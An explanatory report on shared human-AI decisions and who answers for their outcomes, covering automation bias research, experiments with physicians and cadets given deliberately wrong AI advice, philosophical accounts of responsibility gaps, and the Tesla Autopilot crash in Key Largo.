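# Standards for joint human-AI decisions and the division of responsibility for their outcomes

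## Joint decisions, automation bias and the kinds of responsibility

A joint decision is one that draws on both an AI system's output and a person's judgment. Examples include a doctor prescribing a drug after reading a computer's recommendation, and a bank clerk releasing a payment that the bank's software blocked. Such a decision usually involves at least three parties. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or airline, uses it in its own work. The reviewer, such as the doctor or clerk, must accept, change or reject the output.

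Organisations assign a reviewer to an AI system to catch the system's mistakes and to have someone who answers for the outcome. People often confuse these two purposes, but a reviewer can serve the second while failing at the first. This is much of why it is hard to write a standard for joint decisions, meaning a common set of requirements for a whole sector.

### Four ways to share a decision

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. For example, hospital software recommends a dose, but the patient gets nothing until the doctor signs the prescription. In another arrangement, the AI acts and the person may override it, as when a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment by itself and a clerk has the power to release it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the doctor's position a gate and the clerk's a switch. If the person does nothing,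 the recommended dose is never given, but the block on the payment stays in place. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, although an older scale of automation puts the two positions next to each other, at levels 5 and 6, as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

A gate may be no safer than a switch. A doctor who signs every recommendation without reading it is still a gate, because no dose goes out without the signature, but provides no oversight. A clerk with time, training and a working release button may protect people better.

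In another arrangement, the AI and the person judge separately and someone reconciles the results. For example, a teacher and a marking program each grade the same essay without seeing the other's grade, and a second teacher settles any large difference. This arrangement is valuable because the two judgments are independent. Baum and Laux propose testing for independence by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment by other means. The teacher could, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an augmented-reality display could not, and so is badly placed to notice when the display is wrong.

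Finally, the AI may sort cases so that the person sees only some of them. Email filters do this, as does software that passes a recruiter the top fifty of a thousand applications. The recruiter never sees the other 950, so can neither approve nor stop the software's decisions about them. The only person who influenced those decisions was whoever set the cut-off beforehand.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. So one has to ask whether a human is in charge of each decision, rather than of the system as a whole.

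### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, and other evidence less. It leads people to follow wrong outputs (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (errors of omission). For example, a doctor might sign for a dose the software recommended even though the patient's chart plainly rules it out, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert.

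The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights that gave them chances to make both errors, and described the bias as the use of automated cues in place of careful looking and checking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether the aid caused the errors or whether people would miss things anyway. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of them.

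In that experiment, students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling people to be sceptical of a machine is therefore unlikely to be enough, since these students were already too sceptical and followed it anyway. They were undergraduates using a joystick, so newer experiments on working professionals give a better idea of how large the effect is.

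Automation bias affected pilots in the 1990s, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find evidence of it in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they already liked AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to death.

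People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and traced much disuse to false alarms. If the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will be false most of the times it sounds, and people start to ignore it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

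A measure of a reviewer's performance must therefore count both missed errors and wrong overrides. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. If the AI errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and every reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, each reviewer introduces 19 new errors.

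| | AI errors left in place | New errors from overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer who catches 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Reviewer who catches 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |

The first reviewer removes almost half of the errors. The second catches 15 real mistakes and could describe each one to a manager, but leaves more errors than the AI would have made alone.

If the AI makes E errors in N cases, and the reviewer has catch rate c and wrong-override rate w, the number of errors left is (1 − c) × E + w × (N − E). The reviewer helps only if c × E is larger than w × (N − E). With the numbers above, the catch rate has to exceed 38%. The required catch rate rises as the AI makes fewer errors. If it errs in only 10 cases of 1,000, a 2% wrong-override rate adds about 20 errors, so even a reviewer who catches all 10 of the AI's errors increases the total. Sorting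 causes a different problem, because the reviewer can't catch errors in cases they never see.

The sum gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally serious. If the 15 errors that the weaker reviewer caught were missed cancers and the 19 new ones were needless follow-up appointments, most people would keep the reviewer. But someone then has to decide how many needless appointments are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, and a requirement only for "human review" doesn't specify that number.

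### Four senses of "responsible"

Who is responsible if the doctor signs, the dose is too high, and the patient is harmed? *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility requires only a contribution to the harm. The contribution must be a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring the harm about, but it need not be the main cause. The doctor's signature qualifies, and the software's output and the hospital's decision to buy it may too. This is the only sense in which a machine can uncontroversially be responsible for a harm. NHS England advises patient safety investigators not to use the word "cause" because it sounds like blame.

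Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Software can have tasks, but on this account only people and institutions can have duties. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a hospital asks a doctor to check every recommendation but allows ten seconds for each, the role fails this test even if nothing goes wrong.

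Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. Negligence is probably the most important route to liability for joint decisions. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that sort of harm, so causing the harm is not enough by itself.

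Moral responsibility requires a free choice and some ability to foresee its consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty, or of the care we expect people to show one another. The doctor may have caused the overdose yet deserve little blame if the software hid the information that would have revealed the mistake.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will make this common. He assumes that people can be held responsible only for what they control. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The user then accepts the consequences of normal use, and the maker remains responsible for defects. A machine that keeps learning after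 the sale disrupts this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

Matthias gives the example of an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a business meeting at great cost. No one programmed the elevator to do that. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or live with harms for which no one can justly be blamed.

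The main reply to Matthias is that he looks for control in the wrong place. The maker could not foresee this particular wait, but could foresee that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes fail someone. Matthias himself calls errors an unavoidable feature of such learning, and he concedes in a footnote that a maker might answer for selling the elevator without proper warnings. Porter and colleagues likewise insist that responsibility must trace back to the people and institutions that design, approve and use a system. The dispute then depends on how much a person must foresee to be blamed. Most of the responsibility gap closes if foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough, but some of it remains if blame requires foreseeing the particular event. Insurance can still compensate the victim in that case.

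Matthias considered closing the responsibility gap by having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this solution as trivial because the cancer-detecting system he had in mind was meant for places without an expert. Many AI systems are now used alongside an expert, but that expert may have no more control than anyone else.

Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the operator's failure to step in is the easiest part of the story to see, and because stopping the harm was officially the operator's job. A patient's lawyer may also find the doctor the easiest party to sue, which makes the doctor a "liability sink". They report one proposal that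 hospitals use only AI tools that present information, rather than recommend treatments, until lawmakers revise product liability.

But the person nearest to the harm is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and alone bore criminal liability. Uber was not charged, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues treat this as a case of the liability sink but also say that the driver had certainly been negligent, and both can be true. Elish's term is a reason to ask whether the person could in practice have understood what was going on and acted differently, which will often be partly true.

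### Co-responsibility, and whether a machine can bear a share

In practice, "co-responsibility" means a division of responsibility among people and organisations, although the term suggests that a person and a machine share the blame. The AI is only one of the causes of the outcome, and it cannot be legally responsible because, as Porter and colleagues note, AI systems are not legal persons anywhere. Any share of responsibility one might assign to it falls on the firms that provide or deploy it. A provider may be liable for negligence or for a defective product, and a deployer for its own negligence or that of its employees.

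Responsibility can also belong to a group as a whole. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts with the case of British patients who were given contaminated blood products, in which individuals' blame may not add up to the full wrong. Many philosophers would say that the state and the health service are themselves culpable. Taylor (2022), in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, examines the claim that groups could fill the responsibility gap in the same way.

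A minority of philosophers argue that an AI system could itself be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues by analogy with corporations. We cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals, which gives us a provisional reason to think they really are agents. For List, an agent needs something like beliefs, something like goals, and the capacity to act on them, and some AI systems meet these conditions. Moral responsibility requires more than agency, but if a corporation can have it, an AI system might too, under certain conditions. List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have built it to act as a moral agent, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party, or both.

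Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations differ from AI systems in ways that make them a poor model for AI. Porter and colleagues point to one such difference, which is that a company acts through people who could have chosen otherwise, while an AI system has no such choice. List would not accept that a company's agency comes down to that of its members, so the disagreement is partly about what a company is. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, makes the more practical objection that demanding "moral" AI asks too much of current engineering, and that transferring liability only works by applying existing rules about group responsibility. This seems right for current joint decisions, because software has no money and someone else would have to pay the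 victim even if we blamed the software.

### Technical standards and the standard of care

The word "standard" has two meanings in this field. A technical standard is a published specification of how to design, do or test something. A committee writes it in advance for general use, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The standard of care is the conduct that negligence law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the circumstances, and a court decides after the event what it required in the case before it.

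The first can still become evidence of the second. Imagine a technical standard under which doctors must record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A hospital skips this step, a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, and the patient sues. The patient's lawyer can show the court the document, probably with an expert witness who explains how many competent hospitals follow it, and argue that a reasonable hospital would have done the same. The hospital can answer that the standard is new, or that its own safeguard was as good. As a rule, departing from a voluntary standard does not prove negligence, and following one does not rule it out, because a whole profession can be careless. The patient must also still show that the missing step caused the harm. (The EU's harmonised standards have a stronger effect: a provider that follows one gains a presumption that it has met the matching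 legal requirement.)

The wording of a voluntary standard can therefore affect how a court assigns responsibility years later. If a technical standard requires the reviewer to "verify every output" but doesn't limit how many outputs the deployer may send per hour, a court could treat it as evidence against the reviewer, and the standard would have helped create a moral crumple zone. A requirement that the deployer measure the catch rate and give reviewers enough time to maintain it would direct the court's attention to the deployer instead.

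## What physicians and cadets do when the AI is wrong

Newer experiments put doctors and army cadets in the position of Skitka's students. Researchers give them an AI, deliberately make some of its answers wrong, and count how often the participants correct them.

### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

In November 2026, npj Digital Medicine published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0% in the last block. The business writer Mark Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. He adds that only six physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said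 so when the researchers asked them directly.

At the start, the AI alone would have been right in 90% of cases, but the physicians using it were right in about 81%, so they must have replaced at least a tenth of its correct answers with wrong ones. At the end, the AI alone would have been wrong in every case, and the physicians still got more than half right, so they weren't just copying it. But an AI that is always wrong should be easy to notice, and 30 of the 48 didn't report any decline when asked.

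One group had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It is meant to help people notice when the AI disagrees with them and look again. The technique did not improve performance. In the last block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also the rates at which the two groups caught its errors.

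The most likely reason is that the physicians' first judgments were too weak to help. In the last block the researchers mismatched the audio and visual cues, so physicians who judged first were relying on misleading evidence. A physician who is unsure of a heart sound may also take the AI's disagreement to mean they misheard it. With so few participants, some of the 13-point gap could also be chance, so the result is better evidence that cognitive forcing can fail to help than that it does harm.

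This was a laboratory task that tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call their findings initial evidence. Neely doubts that a claims assessor or a junior lawyer who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Neely may be right about attention, but an experienced assessor may know claims better than a trainee doctor knows heart sounds.

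The researchers recommend organisation-level controls because a deployer can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer could. Neely would add seeded-error tests, which put known mistakes into the reviewers' work.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

A trial in Pakistan tested a broader skill, diagnosis with a chatbot, on doctors whose training was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

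Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The physicians with unmodified advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

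The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes physicians whom the planted errors could not have misled.

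However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians with planted errors may have done worse partly because the advice misled them and partly because they lacked the good advice the other group had. Only the first effect is automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline without AI advice. So wrong advice can be worse than no advice, although the trial in Pakistan can't show how much worse.

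### Cadets and the general public

Time pressure might make soldiers defer to machines even more than doctors do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from what the survey called an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

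Horowitz and Kahn had already run the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. For comparison with the cadets, the researchers selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, a cadet had about an 8% chance of following it and a member of the public about 18%.

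The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was "still undergoing testing". The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

Rejecting correct advice can be just as serious as following wrong advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make this by far the more common error in their experiment.

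But that figure is probably too high. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, which is roughly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice of any kind. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

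### Whether training is a remedy

The two studies give only weak support for training. Every doctor in the Pakistan trial had taken a 20-hour course, and planted errors still lowered their scores, so the course isn't enough to prevent this. But without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. The cadets did better than the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and were already better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds against the public's 52%.

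The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. They suggest that military training, including training with AI, may explain it. But background in AI did not predict whether a person followed wrong advice, which is some reason to doubt that training with AI made the difference. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as practice at making decisions under pressure or the expectation of one day having to do so for real.

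The tasks also differed. A cadet could check the AI's answer against a picture in a few seconds, whereas a doctor had to work through a case with no answer key. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This could explain much of the contrast between the doctors and the cadets, even if their training made no difference. Experience in the task also seems to help. When the AI was wrong, experienced mammogram readers lost less accuracy than beginners, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that they still lost a lot.

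Training may help people benefit from a correct AI more than it helps them catch a wrong one. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a Saudi university, describes four studies of doctors using language models. It reports that AI training has benefits but that physicians remain vulnerable when the model errs. After a course, an organisation's reviewers could therefore get better results on average but still catch few of the AI's errors.

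### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an attentive reviewer can go wrong by treating the AI as a second opinion when it isn't one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much an independent second opinion adds. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is about 6.5%. If both flagged the patient from separate evidence, the chance is about 83%.

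Suppose instead that the AI read the scan in the same way as the doctor, so that its flag only repeats the doctor's. The chance is still 6.5%. Taking the AI's agreement as independent confirmation is a mistake called correlation neglect. A doctor who makes it will believe the chance is 83%, and may start a treatment that the patient very probably doesn't need.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number, such as the severity of an illness, from a common pool of clues. The clues are equally informative, and their errors are independent. The person knows how reliable each estimate is on its own and gives the more reliable one more weight. The person's only mistake is to assume that the two estimates rest on separate clues. The model measures performance by the average squared error.

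The result depends on the overlap, λ, which is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let p be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand (precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means a better estimate). Let h be the precision of the person's estimate and a that of the AI's, and let T = p + h + a. The expected errors are then:

- Person alone: 1 / (p + h)
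- AI alone: 1 / (p + a)
- Person with AI: 1 / T + 2λa / T²

The first term of the last formula is the error the person would have if the two estimates really were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. If the person already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the AI's help always reduces the person's error. If the person already has more than half, the AI helps only when a is larger than (p + h)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI increases the person's error.

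The table applies these formulas to a case in which p = 1, h = 1, and two-thirds of the AI's clues overlap with the person's. The last column is for an ideal reviewer who allows for the overlap correctly.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal reviewer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

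The person would do slightly better without the weakest AI. When the AI is as good as the person, the two together do better than either alone. The strongest AI still helps the person, but it would do better alone. In this example, when the overlap is above 75%, the best choice is always either the person alone or the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a human reviewer. But this holds only if reviewers never learn to allow for the overlap, since the ideal reviewer in their model never makes the AI's estimate worse. The paper is theoretical, presents no new data, and leaves measuring the overlap in real jobs to future work. The assumption that people know how reliable the AI is seems especially optimistic, given that Skitka's students misjudged their aid's accuracy.

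Even so, the model supports choosing an AI for what it adds to human judgment, not just for its accuracy. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. A hospital whose staff already read X-rays well might gain more from software that searches old records than from software that reads the same X-rays slightly better.

### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

The model's prediction fits older evidence. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were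 in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed more promise.

The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but later medical studies found similar results. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It partly attributes such results to people's reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate. This reluctance appears in about three-quarters of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

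In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI had rated severe narrowing as highly probable in every one of those cases, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most of their errors were in patients whose valves were severely narrowed but whose measurements looked less alarming, and they persisted in these errors despite the AI's correct assessment. They did read the scans faster and more consistently with the AI.

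Doctors can therefore trust an AI too much in one setting and too little in another. The averages don't justify removing the reviewer, because most of these studies compare accuracy while the AI is working normally, and an organisation also wants a reviewer for when it fails. In the last block of the heart-sound study, even inattentive physicians did much better than an AI that was always wrong. Whether that protection justifies the wrong overrides depends on how often the AI fails badly, which these studies weren't designed to measure.

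### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on an AI for long enough may also become worse at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

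The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before doctors began using the AI with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. One explanation is that doctors who were used to the AI's prompts searched less carefully without them.

The main objection is that the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer growths with or without AI. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have lost concentration rather than ability, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to measure reviewers' unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't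 establish that AI causes lasting loss of skill.

### When the reviewer has only one option

People may also behave differently if they don't feel responsible for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose from six actions, but an AI greyed out those it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. They could also reject them all. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did, and the researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

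Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, the restrictions did not change how responsible people thought the AI was, but its results section includes a significant difference between those with one option and those with six.

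Giving people a single option made their decisions more accurate, because the AI always left the correct action available. Cutting the options to four or two didn't measurably help. So the only restriction that improved safety in this experiment left people with no real choice. They could still have refused the option, but participants rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

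This was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants weren't professional overseers. Feeling less responsible may be reasonable, because someone who can only approve the AI's choice or do nothing has little control. Faas and colleagues warn that such a person may become a scapegoat. They also warn designers against adding a bad option next to the good one just to make overseers feel responsible.

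### Which remedies have evidence

Of the remedies meant to help reviewers notice the AI's mistakes, explanations have the weakest record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The software company Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy dropped by 11 points even though the AI's answers came with explanations. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, especially if checking the explanation takes as much work as checking the answer.

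The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that it reduced over-reliance compared with showing people explanations, though participants disliked the designs that worked best. The heart-sound study found no benefit. Both results make sense if cognitive forcing works only for people who can do the task reasonably well unaided. The cadet experiment fits this explanation too, since every participant answered before seeing the advice and could work out the answers in the easier rounds. But nobody saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

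A more promising remedy is to warn reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

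The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light may have helped because it also showed physicians that other models had rated the advice as doubtful. The light would fail if all the models made the same mistake, which is more likely for a natural error than for one that researchers planted in one model's output. A green light on a wrong answer could make the physician even less likely to catch it. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects.

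Some older evidence supports holding people accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students doing a simulated flying task that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students showed less automation bias than the others. The gauges in the task matter because they let students check the aid. An overseer with only one button would have the same incentive to be careful but no means of acting on it.

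## Driving: the Key Largo Autopilot crash and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Drivers who use driver assistance can check the machine by looking through the windscreen, and they have to answer for the result. Both conditions helped the accountable students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment. Some drivers still stop looking, and if someone dies, the law has to divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In the United States a jury does this after the crash, unless the parties settle. Britain's Parliament has tried to do it in advance, but only for cars that need no supervision.

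The car industry grades automation from Level 0, where features only give the driver information, to Level 5. Insurance Journal puts Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2 because it requires the driver's constant input and supervision. Tesla is the provider and the driver is the reviewer, but there is no organisation between them like the hospital between a software firm and a doctor. So usually only the manufacturer has the records that would show a particular driver keeps losing attention.

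### What the driver and the car each did

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, thinking its driver assistance would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. After dark on 25 April, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane rural road. Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarised what happened next in her pre-trial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), and the two sides in the case agreed on most of it.

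Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which it limits to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

McGee had been on hold with an airline when he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't use its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled those brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which a driver looking at the floor had little chance of seeing.

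The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. A car at 62 mph covers about 91 feet a second, so the junction was in view for about 11 seconds.

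McGee also accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He told the jury that driving safely was entirely his responsibility, though he had counted on Autopilot to help with his errors and felt let down by it. People can know they are supposed to supervise a machine and still rely on it, as Skitka's students did.

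### Whether Autopilot invited the inattention

The victims' lawyers had no need to show that McGee was careful. They argued that Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot in a way that made this sort of carelessness likely, and had left out the safeguards against it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three safeguards that they said were missing:

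- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on Card Sound Road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Tesla warned in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet let drivers turn it on elsewhere, which supported the argument for geofencing. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they suit and get better at sensing whether drivers are paying attention. Tesla was one of the six and did not respond.

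The evidence about McGee himself was probably more damaging. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disables Autopilot because the driver has ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company gave him no extra training and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

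The federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, later supported the general argument, concluding that Autopilot did much of the driving but little to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead people to trust it too much. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

The marketing argument is weaker as an explanation of this crash. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims, and he said they did not affect his decision to buy the car. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, admitted that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, although 7% of a large number of drivers could still cause many crashes.

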